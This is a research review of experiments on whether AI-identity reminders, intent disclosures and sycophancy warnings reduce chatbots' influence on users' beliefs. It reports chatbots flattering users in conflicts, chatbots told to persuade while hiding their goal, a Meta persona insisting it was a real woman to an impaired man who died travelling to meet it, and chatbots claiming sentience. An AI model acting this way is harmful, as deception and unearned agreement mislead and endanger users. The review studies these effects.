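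These results are compatible if a caveat's effect depends on whether it is about the source or the claim. The cues in sleeper-effect experiments typically discredit a source, and people easily forget where they learned something. A verdict such as "false" is about the claim itself, so people may recall the two together. A hedge on one of the chatbot's claims would then affect beliefs for longer than a remark about the chatbot, though this explanation still needs a direct test.

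The research closest to an affirming dialogue is on people's beliefs about themselves. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked students to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and gave them false feedback, so that some thought they were very good at it and others very bad. The researchers then explained that they had decided the feedback in advance, regardless of the students' answers. This is about as strong as a caveat can be, since it removes all the evidence for the belief. Students given flattering feedback still rated their ability higher than those given discouraging feedback, an effect known as belief perseverance.

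This probably happens because people who hear they are good at something think of explanations for it, and they still believe those explanations after the feedback is withdrawn. Ruth has been doing the same thing by rereading old emails in light of what the chatbot suggested, and a caveat about the chatbot doesn't address the reasons she has found for herself. (Even flattery that people recognize as insincere can work on them.) In a second experiment, Ross and his co-authors also explained perseverance itself in the debriefing, which largely eliminated the students' mistaken views of their own ability. Like the specific warning in the minibus experiment, this explanation described how the error happens. A similar warning about sycophancy might explain that users tend to find their own evidence for whatever a chatbot has agreed with.

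### A confession that never happened

In the minibus experiment, the correction came after the misinformation. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, instead told people that a video was fake before they watched it. They preregistered their three experiments (175, 275 and 223 participants), publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data. In the first two, participants watched what looked like secret footage of a local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the admission. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

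In the first experiment, people who had read that the video was a deepfake gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. Of the 75 people who were warned, 52 agreed afterwards that the video was fake. Those 52 also gave an average rating of 0.87, and 28 of them cited what Carter had said in the video to explain their verdict.

The second experiment added a group with no warning, a group with a general warning that deepfakes exist, and a real video with the same script. These were the average guilt ratings:

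| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The control group averaged −0.29, so without a warning the fake confession added 2.43 points. The specific warning reduced that effect by 1.52 points, or about 63%. That is a large reduction for a single sentence and a short definition, but more than a third of the video's influence remained.

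The general warning reduced guilt ratings for the fake video by almost as much as the specific one, which seems to contradict the minibus experiment. But it didn't make people more likely to think the video was fake, and it also lowered ratings for the real confession. It appears to have made people doubt video in general. Going by the table, if a platform put specific warnings only on fakes, guilt ratings would average about 0.62 for fake confessions and 2.18 for real ones. With a general warning on everything, the averages would be 0.73 and 1.49, a gap about half as large. These figures are rough because each group had only 34 to 40 people. The specific warning helps people tell true from false, even where it lowers belief in the fake no more than a general warning does.

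In the third experiment, the video showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. People who watched the fake video with a specific warning gave an average rating of 1.04, about halfway between "impossible to say" and the 2.00 average from people who watched the real video without a warning. Half of the 30 people who believed the warning still relied on the confession.

One reasonable objection to these results is that Carter is a fictional character, so participants may have treated his confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, although no participant gave any sign of it in their written explanation. The people who believed the warning also weren't a random group, so comparing them with the control group gives weaker evidence than comparing the whole groups, though the whole groups differed in the same direction.

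The main result has since held up in larger samples. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 people each, in which a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning again reduced the video's influence without removing it. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness was a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. This lowered guilt ratings too, but the warning then added less than it did for a respected doctor, and the two together removed only about half of the effect. Stacking reasons to distrust a source therefore brings diminishing returns, so adding an identity reminder to a sycophancy warning may achieve little more than the sycophancy warning alone. (Earlier work that Spearing and colleagues cite did find that discrediting AI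 as a source made a later correction more effective.)

Politicians' reputations seem to suffer in the same way. In a study reported in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), fact-checks did not undo all of the damage.

### Labels and caveats that work

Fact-checkers' labels on social media have worked better. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with 14,133 people. Participants judged true and false news posts, either with no labels or with labels on most of the false ones. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. A warning can therefore work on people who distrust its source, which is encouraging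 for caveats in chats where users trust the chatbot and resent the interruption.

Most belief in the false headlines survived the labels, so these results and the deepfake experiments both show partial effects and differ mainly in emphasis. The labels also had advantages that chat caveats rarely have. Each label appeared next to a single post and gave an outsider's verdict on it, and readers mostly had no personal stake in the post. Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared this kind of label with a general warning about misleading articles. The general warning lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones, much as the general deepfake warning lowered belief in the real confession.

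Caveats in science news are the closest parallel in earlier research to hedges in AI conversations. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019), Bott and colleagues ran four experiments in which people read news stories with or without sentences such as "Further research is needed to validate the results". Readers picked up the caution and found the stories no less interesting. This counts against two common worries, that readers skip such sentences and that hedging puts them off. The research on specificity would also predict this result, because each caveat concerned the finding readers had just read about. But the result may not apply to Ruth, because she would like to be right about her colleague, while these readers had no reason to want the findings to be true.

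Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether news stories repeat the caveats in press releases. They randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine press offices to different treatments, one of which added an explicit statement about whether the research could show cause and effect. Press offices didn't always follow the instructions. Whether or not they did, 15% of news stories carried such a statement when the researchers had asked for one and 10% when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. When a press release did contain the statement, 20% of the resulting stories repeated it, and no stories included one when the press release didn't. The caveats did not make the press releases less likely to get coverage.

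The trial measured what journalists wrote and did not directly test readers' beliefs. Journalists dropped the caveat in four out of five stories, which suggests a problem for chats. When Ruth tells a friend what the chatbot said, she will probably leave out the chatbot's caveat too. If the friend agrees, that will then seem to her like independent support.

### Predictions for chat caveats

The first prediction is that specific caveats will work better than general ones. A caveat can be specific by identifying the item to doubt, as the deepfake and fact-check labels did, or by explaining how people go wrong, as the specific warning in the minibus experiment and the fuller debriefing by Ross and his co-authors did. A hedge can identify a doubtful claim, and a sycophancy warning can explain how people go wrong. Identity reminders and general error warnings do neither, so they should have the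 smallest effects on belief. If a general caveat does lower belief, it should also lower belief in the chatbot's correct answers. An experiment that included only wrong or sycophantic replies would miss this drawback and could make a general caveat look as good as a specific one.

A caveat should also work better if it offers another explanation than if it only denies or doubts the first. For Ruth, "The organizer may have reused an old list, and a rushed morning would explain the email" should work better than "I can't be sure that this was deliberate". Good evidence supports this prediction for stories about events, where the alternative was a fact. The prediction is less certain for conflicts in which nobody knows the truth, and least certain for beliefs about oneself, where the user may not want an alternative.

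It is harder to predict whether a caveat would work better in the chatbot's reply or in a separate banner. Corrections work better when they come from the source of the error, which favors the chatbot, but disclosures create less pressure to comply when they come from someone else, which favors a banner. The chatbot's caveat would also be closer to the affirming reply, which is another point in its favor. The evidence slightly favors putting caveats in the chatbot's reply, but an experiment comparing the same wording in both places would settle the question better than arguments from older research.

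Finally, researchers need to measure a caveat's effect after a delay of a week or more. Caveats that discredit the chatbot should fade faster than caveats about a particular claim, so a sycophancy warning could have a larger effect than a hedge right after the chat but a smaller one later. The later effect is often the one that matters. For example, Ruth may save the chatbot's draft and send it the following week, when she next feels left out.

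## Telling users that they are talking to an AI, or what it is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) is the most direct comparison so far between telling users that they are talking to an AI and telling them what it is trying to do. In late July 2026, each of the 1,500 participants, all adults in the UK, had a short conversation with a chatbot that was trying to win their support for a policy. The study randomly assigned them to see no caveat, a reminder that they were talking to an AI, or the same reminder with a statement of what the chatbot was trying to do. The reminder followed the logic of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply just after the conversations took place.

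### One chatbot, three disclosures

Each participant rated one policy, drawn at random from 60, on a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 100 (strongly in favor). They then chatted with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for two to six rounds and rated the policy again. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and to not reveal its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot's server had no record of which caveat each participant saw, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to it.

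| Arm | What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure (509 people) | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| Identity reminder (494) | A card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat, then a banner throughout | 13.1 points |
| Identity reminder plus intent disclosure (497) | The same card with the chatbot's goal and instructions added, then a banner that mentioned the goal | 6.3 points |

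The identity reminder was about as prominent as any company is likely to make it. Participants had to stay on the card for ten seconds, and the banner appeared above and below the messages. Afterwards, 97.8% correctly remembered the label, but the reminder made no detectable difference to how much the chatbot changed their views.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned an equivalence test to check whether any effect of the reminder was small. Before collecting data, they decided to treat effects of up to 3.7 points in either direction (a *d* of about 0.15) as negligible. They then ran two one-sided tests, one to rule out a reduction of 3.7 points or more and the other to rule out an increase of that size. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3.7 and 3.7 points.

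After adjustment for people's starting views, the difference between the identity reminder and no disclosure was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so the test succeeded. The test's range was fairly wide, because 3.7 points is more than a quarter of the chatbot's 12.6-point effect. But the interval is narrower, so the reminder probably removed at most about 2 of those points.

Adding the intent disclosure roughly halved the shift, reducing it by 6.83 points (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each policy's estimate towards the overall average, but the effect also appeared separately in the more and the less persuasive halves of the set.

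### Why the identity reminder did so little

The simplest explanation is that participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every arm, 98 or 99% said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. A "This chatbot is AI" banner in affirming chats (covered in the next section) had no effect either.

But a label can fail to make a message less persuasive even when it tells people something new. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read a short AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label crediting the message to an expert AI model, some saw one crediting it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but among those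 who saw no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message and 39% thought a human had.

The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed that shift by 0.11 points compared with no label, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Compared with the human label, it lowered the shift by about one point, a difference that could be due to chance. These results don't settle whether an AI label makes messages less persuasive, because the label described "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", and the word "expert" may have added as much trust as "AI" took away. Gallegos and colleagues also collected their data in 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

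In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Participants' confidence in these beliefs fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, again with no significant difference between the two descriptions.

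The word "expert" implied a human without saying so. In that arm, 45% of people later described the other party in terms that clearly meant a person, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin said that the source of an argument could still matter in other settings.

Telling people they were talking to an AI seems to have made a chatbot less persuasive in at least one study. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who held conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19 talk to a chatbot. Confidence in those beliefs fell by about 7 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers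 had expected the opposite, since people might feel less judged by a machine. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain the gap.

This comparison is flawed because Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human arm who doubted that they were talking to a human, leaving about 180, but applied no similar test in the AI arm. The people who remained in the human arm may therefore have been more trusting to begin with. Even if the gap is real, it shows what happens when people learn that they are talking to a machine but would otherwise have believed it was a human, and hardly anyone who opens a chatbot is in that position.

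Earlier studies often found that people think less of content once they know an AI wrote it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, covers experiments in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. In another experiment in the survey, people rated a source as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice. A label can therefore lower people's opinion of a source without making its advice less influential.

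AI labels do work on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labels on social media posts with AI-made images reduced belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The difference is likely because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, so the label "AI-generated" removes the reason to believe it. An argument doesn't depend on its author in the same way. When Ruth's chatbot tells her that a pattern is forming, it is interpreting facts she supplied, and those facts look the same to her whoever interprets them.

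### Why the intent disclosure did more

Participants who saw the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure, and 15.5% of them used an explicit phrase of disagreement such as "not convinced", compared with about 7% in each of the other arms. They also reported arguing back more in their heads (0.49 points higher on a seven-point scale than with the identity reminder alone) and being more aware that someone was trying to influence them (0.71 points higher). Anger hardly changed. The disclosure seems to have prompted people to check the arguments, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about these reactions after the second policy rating, so they can't show that arguing back caused the smaller shift.

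The results also don't show which part of the disclosure caused the effect. The card named the position the chatbot would argue for, warned that its goal was to change the reader's opinion, described its methods, and quoted its instructions. It also revealed that the chatbot had been told not to admit what it was doing. That last detail could matter a great deal, because people may resist a chatbot more when it is hiding something than when it only has a point of view. An honest operator would have no such order to reveal, so its disclosure might have a smaller effect.

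Some of the reduction could also come from people being reluctant to report that a chatbot changed their opinion after reading that it was built to do so. A second measurement weeks later would help test this, and would also show whether the disclosure's effect fades, as the sleeper effect predicts. No group rated the policy twice without a persuasive chat, so the experiment shows that the disclosure removed 6 or 7 points but not exactly what share of the chatbot's influence that was. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, so the same disclosure might remove fewer points on an average policy.

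About a fifth of participants failed to recall the intent disclosure correctly, despite the compulsory ten seconds and the banners. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated in an unplanned analysis that the disclosure reduced the shift by 8.6 points among people who took it in, assuming it had no effect on anyone else. A shorter card might therefore have worked better, but it is unclear which parts matter and which could be cut.

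Whether a smaller shift is good depends on what the chatbot was telling people. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-4o in 2025, an automated fact-check rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Some resistance to a chatbot like that seems healthy. But a caveat about a chatbot's aims or leanings can also make people less likely to give up false beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, GPT-4.1 tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the idea that each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for citizens. A strong warning that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced the correction by 28%. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, the share who completely changed their minds fell from 34% to 22%.

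The warned participants in that experiment also wrote more and argued more. So a caveat about a chatbot's motives seems to make people push back whether the chatbot is right or wrong, without making them better at telling which it is.

Companies have little reason to volunteer an intent disclosure, because participants who saw one found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for organizations that used them. The reminder that they were talking to an AI had no such effect on the campaign's reputation. An operator could also describe its aims misleadingly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that intent disclosures should be compulsory and open to audit. They suggest using the EU's political advertising rules as a model, since those already require advertisers to identify the sponsor.

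### An intent disclosure for a chatbot that agrees

The chatbot in this experiment argued a case, whereas Ruth's chatbot flatters her. An intent disclosure would be harder to write for Ruth's chatbot because there may be no intent to disclose. Chatbots usually become sycophantic through training, without anyone instructing them to take the user's side. A card quoting the real instructions for Ruth's chatbot might contain only "be helpful and supportive". An operator could truthfully disclose an intent if, for example, it had told a companion chatbot to keep users talking for as long as possible. In most other cases it could only describe a tendency, which would make the disclosure a sycophancy warning.

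People also have less to argue with when a chatbot agrees with them. In the UK experiment, people who strongly supported a policy at the start argued back about two points less on the seven-point scale than people who strongly opposed it. If the disclosure works by prompting counterarguments, Ruth probably has few of them ready. It is mildly encouraging that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the disclosure prompted less counterarguing among people who already supported the policy than among others. But they tested this only for counterarguing and anger, and the chatbot still had instructions to push supporters further, which is different from telling you that you are right about a colleague.

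### What users believe about the chatbot itself

Reminding Ruth that she is talking to an AI might be worthwhile if it corrects what she believes about the chatbot, even if it doesn't change her view of her colleague. New York's lawmakers hope for a similar correction.

In the closest experiment, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 470 Americans watched either no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other three groups. The machine and tool videos did not lower ratings compared with watching no video.

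For emotions, this could be because the average rating was only 1.75 and could hardly fall further. But the average for cognitive abilities such as knowing things was 4.60, which had plenty of room to fall, and the machine video didn't lower that either. If several minutes of explanation about how language models work don't make people see less of a mind in them, a one-line reminder is unlikely to. Earlier research is consistent with this. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, people go on attributing minds to artificial systems even after learning that the systems are artificial.

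People who had watched the tool video did feel more confident about getting language models to do what they wanted than people who had watched nothing, which is not the purpose of a caveat. In a second experiment with 604 people, Chen and colleagues measured reliance on an AI's answers to factual questions, some of which contradicted themselves. The videos made no difference overall, but people who had watched the machine video relied on 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups. Explaining how the system works may therefore help people notice visible errors, but a reply that consistently agrees with Ruth contains no contradiction for her to notice.

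A chatbot could also deny having feelings, as ChatGPT does when users ask. No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of such a denial. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a test of the opposite, in which participants talked to an AI that claimed to be sentient. Their average rating of its sentience rose from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100, and most treated the claim as a pretense. If an outright claim has such a small effect on the average person, a denial probably has little to correct.

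### When the chatbot contradicts its label

Average effects are a poor guide to how the people most at risk will respond. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. It repeatedly told him that it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. He set out to meet it, fell on the way and later died of his injuries. The chat had a notice at the top that the messages were generated by AI, but the persona's first few texts had pushed it off the screen.

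One case can't show how much the notice mattered, and he may never have read it. But it does show how an identity reminder can fail when the chatbot contradicts it. The UK experiment could not have revealed this, because its label and chatbot never contradicted each other. The Meta chat had a single impersonal notice, while the chatbot wrote warmly and answered his doubts directly whenever he raised them.

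Contradictions of this kind are common in delusional conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes the chat histories of people who had been drawn into them. In all but one participant's logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. These people were far from typical users, and we can't tell from the logs whether the chatbot's claims caused their beliefs or followed them. Still, a company that relies on a banner should at least check that its chatbot doesn't contradict it, especially when users seem to want it to.

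### Whether reminders can do harm

Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo think that identity reminders could hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. Their February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* draws on other people's research and contains no new experiment.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* cites evidence that people who form close relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to, and become attached anyway. It then describes two ways a reminder could backfire. A reminder could make isolated people feel lonelier by pointing out that their one source of support isn't a person. It could also encourage them to reveal more, since people often confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to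 deepen attachment. In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo adds that users who reveal more take a privacy risk, since companion apps don't have a therapist's legal duty of confidentiality.

Their most serious concern is that a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide had expressed a similar wish in a final message. That is a reason for great care with users in crisis, but not evidence that a reminder has ever had this effect.

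The claim about confiding has some support from interviews. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), a user of the companion app Replika found it easier to open up "because she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you." But this user knew that without a reminder. It is hard to see how reminders could be useless because users already know they are talking to a machine, yet also make them confide more. Both claims can be true only if a reminder brings that fact back to mind when the user has stopped thinking about it. The case for New York's three-hourly reminder depends on the same assumption. Supporters expect the interruption to weaken attachment, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that it will cause distress or strengthen the attachment.

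A trial could settle this, but none seems to have randomly assigned people to get periodic reminders or not. Researchers have already run trials to which they could have added reminders. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. It measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which are close to the outcomes in dispute. It varied the chatbot's voice and the topics of conversation, but not whether the chatbot reminded people what it was. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of talking to Replika with three weeks of playing a game. That comparison could show how a companion chatbot affects people's social lives, but not whether a reminder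 would change the effect.

Until someone runs such a trial, companies face conflicting advice about users in distress. The European Commission expects repeated reminders in conversations with these users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are riskiest in those conversations, and want researchers to find out when a chatbot should withhold reminders. A company that must show reminders can test their wording and timing on less vulnerable users first, and measure loneliness and distress as well as attachment.

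## Warning users that the chatbot will agree with them

Unlike an identity reminder, a sycophancy warning tells users which way the chatbot is likely to be wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether this helps. Its 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that took their side throughout. Seeing a sycophancy warning lowered participants' opinion of the chatbot, but had no clear effect on how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

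### Four banners above the same chatbot

The set-up copied the live chats by Cheng and colleagues. Participants had to recall a dispute from their own past that resembled at least one of four ambiguous scenarios, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. The chatbot again had instructions to approve of the user's actions. It also had instructions not to reveal this, and not to suggest an action such as apologizing unless the user asked about it.

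The four groups differed only in the banner above the chat, which stayed there for the whole conversation. One group saw no banner. Another saw an identity reminder, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third saw "This chatbot is AI" followed by a sycophancy warning, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the third group's banner plus a sentence about evidence that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being.

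The table shows how each group differed from the group with no banner, in standard deviations (*d*). The last two rows are belief and intention outcomes, with 95% intervals.

| Measure | Identity reminder | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its perceived objectivity | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
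| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its replies | No clear change | No clear change | −0.14 |
| Being in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair things | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The identity reminder had no detectable effect on any measure, even trust. The two sycophancy warnings slightly lowered most ratings of the chatbot, but neither clearly changed how much people felt it understood, validated and cared for them, even with a banner about unearned validation in front of them.

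The drop in people's intention to use the chatbot again could matter even if the warning does nothing within any one chat, because if Ruth goes back less often, the chatbot has fewer chances to affirm her. But this is only a stated intention. A company that depends on people coming back also has a commercial reason not to show such a banner.

The study didn't test whether participants remembered the banner. They could start typing without reading it, whereas participants in the UK experiment on intent disclosures had to look at a card for ten seconds first. If only half of the participants in this study took in the warning, its effect on that half would be about twice the average in the table.

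### How much influence the warnings could have removed

The paper's title says the labels didn't shift the chatbot's influence, a stronger claim than the results justify. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that a benefit below *d* = 0.15 would be too small to matter. They would conclude that a banner had no meaningful effect on an outcome only if the 95% interval ruled out a benefit of that size.

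By this rule, the results for users' belief that they were in the right are inconclusive for both sycophancy warnings, because the intervals extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20. For willingness to repair things, the longer warning meets the rule, because any improvement was probably no more than 0.09. The shorter warning doesn't, because its interval extends to an improvement of 0.17.

The threshold of 0.15 is also much stricter for people's willingness to repair a conflict than for their belief that they were in the right. In the live chats by Cheng and colleagues, the gap between the approving and disapproving chatbots was a *d* of roughly 0.25 for repair and 0.6 for being in the right. The threshold is more than half of the first gap but only about a quarter of the second. A banner that undid half of the damage to people's willingness to apologize could therefore have counted as having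 no meaningful effect.

All four groups talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so we can't tell from this experiment what share of its influence a warning removed. We can roughly estimate a warning's effect in points if we assume that answers varied as much as in the earlier live chats, where the standard deviation was about 1.6 points. Those chats used the same rating scale and nearly the same instructions. On that assumption, the longer warning lowered people's sense of being in the right by about 0.15 points out of seven, with an interval from a reduction of about 0.3 points to a negligible increase.

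That would be about 14% of the one-point gap between the approving and disapproving chatbots. But a warning can remove only the approving chatbot's share of that gap, which may be nearer half a point. The best estimate is closer to 30% of that share, and anything from nothing to around 60% would fit the data. Because the half-point figure is itself a guess, these percentages mainly show how little the experiment rules out.

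The two sycophancy warnings share most of their wording, so combining them is reasonable. With groups of equal size, their average effect on users' belief that they were in the right is a *d* of about −0.085 (interval roughly −0.18 to 0.01). The study didn't plan for this combined estimate, but it fits a small benefit slightly better than no benefit. The combined effect on repair is close to zero.

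The evidence that a warning changes perceptions more than beliefs is also weaker than it looks. The shorter warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, a statistically significant effect, and the sense of being in the right by 0.08, which was not significant. The 0.03 difference between these effects could easily be due to chance. To establish a difference, researchers would have to compare the two effects directly, with either more participants or a warning that changes perceptions more than this one did.

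In the experiment that Cheng and colleagues added for the *Science* version, 801 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that supposedly came from an AI or from another person. Sycophantic replies raised their sense of being in the right by 1.55 points, regardless of the supposed source. The effect was stronger among people who found the adviser more objective, which gives some reason to think that making a chatbot seem less objective would reduce its influence. But this is only a correlation, and people may call an adviser objective because they already agree with it. Even if perceived objectivity matters, a drop of 0.11 standard deviations is too small to change beliefs by much.

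### Noticing sycophancy and training people to counter it

In political chats, too, sycophancy warnings may do little. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Marvel and Ju (2026), *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions. (Inoculation means teaching people in advance how a kind of manipulation works so that they can resist it.)

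Users who are warned that a chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong still have to work out when it is doing so, which seems to be hard. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people used two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, for problem-solving tasks, and half said they had noticed no difference. In later interviews, many described a difference but attributed it entirely to how they had worded their questions. Ruth could make the same mistake by thinking the chatbot agrees with her because she explained the situation well.

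Knowing about sycophancy in general may not help much either. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot's effect on decisions did not differ significantly between participants who mentioned sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI tools and those who did not. This is weak evidence because the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because the ordinary chatbot in that experiment mostly improved decisions.

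Training could teach users what to do about sycophancy as well as warn them about it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tried this with 60 people who had little experience with chatbots. Participants ranked items by how useful they would be in survival scenarios, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final ranking. They did this twice before the training and twice after.

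All 60 participants first watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 watched a second video with general advice on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned how to counter sycophancy, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt, asking for criticism, and requesting evidence.

The sycophancy training didn't make final rankings more accurate than the general advice did, and neither group clearly improved after the videos. The chatbot kept recommending users' wrong items about as often as before. With the trained group, though, it became less likely to put a wrong item at exactly the position the user had chosen. The odds of this fell by about three-quarters relative to the change in the other group (odds ratio 0.26, interval 0.09 to 0.73). Part of that fall may be a return to normal, because on a related measure the chatbot had copied the trained group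 more closely from the start.

Both groups saw the first video, so the experiment can't compare people who had heard about sycophancy with people who hadn't. It also had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. The results suggest that training can change the chatbot's replies by changing what users type, but that this may not lead to better decisions. A company that adds "ask me for the other side" to a caveat should therefore check the user's final decision as well as the quality of the next reply.

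### Political warnings that changed more

Warnings seem to work better when a chatbot argues against the user. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports that a short text cut political persuasion by about half in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The text explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue.

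The first experiment was about housing policy, and its outcome measure combined four attitude questions with a choice of which of two organizations should receive a $100 donation. The second covered 15 political topics. The chatbot argued against each participant's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant started near the middle of the scale. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced the shift in attitudes by 3.2 points out of 100, and the more specific one reduced it by 3.5.

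The reported reduction of 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%) is an average of the percentage reductions for each topic and style of argument. In points, the average reduction was 2.06 out of 100 (0.73 to 3.40), which is about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people who saw no warning moved on average. The two methods weight the topics differently, and the 8.42 figure is very uncertain, so the evidence that the warning reduced movement at all is stronger than the evidence that it reduced it by about half.

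The estimated effects in these experiments are similar in absolute size to the one in the banner experiment, although the results look like opposites. The banner experiment's 0.15-point reduction in people's sense of being in the right is equivalent to about 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. Its interval includes zero, while the interval for the political effect doesn't. This could be partly because Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes before and after the chat, which removes much of the variation between people, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked about being in the right only once, at the end. The banner experiment may therefore have missed an effect about as large as the one the political experiments found.

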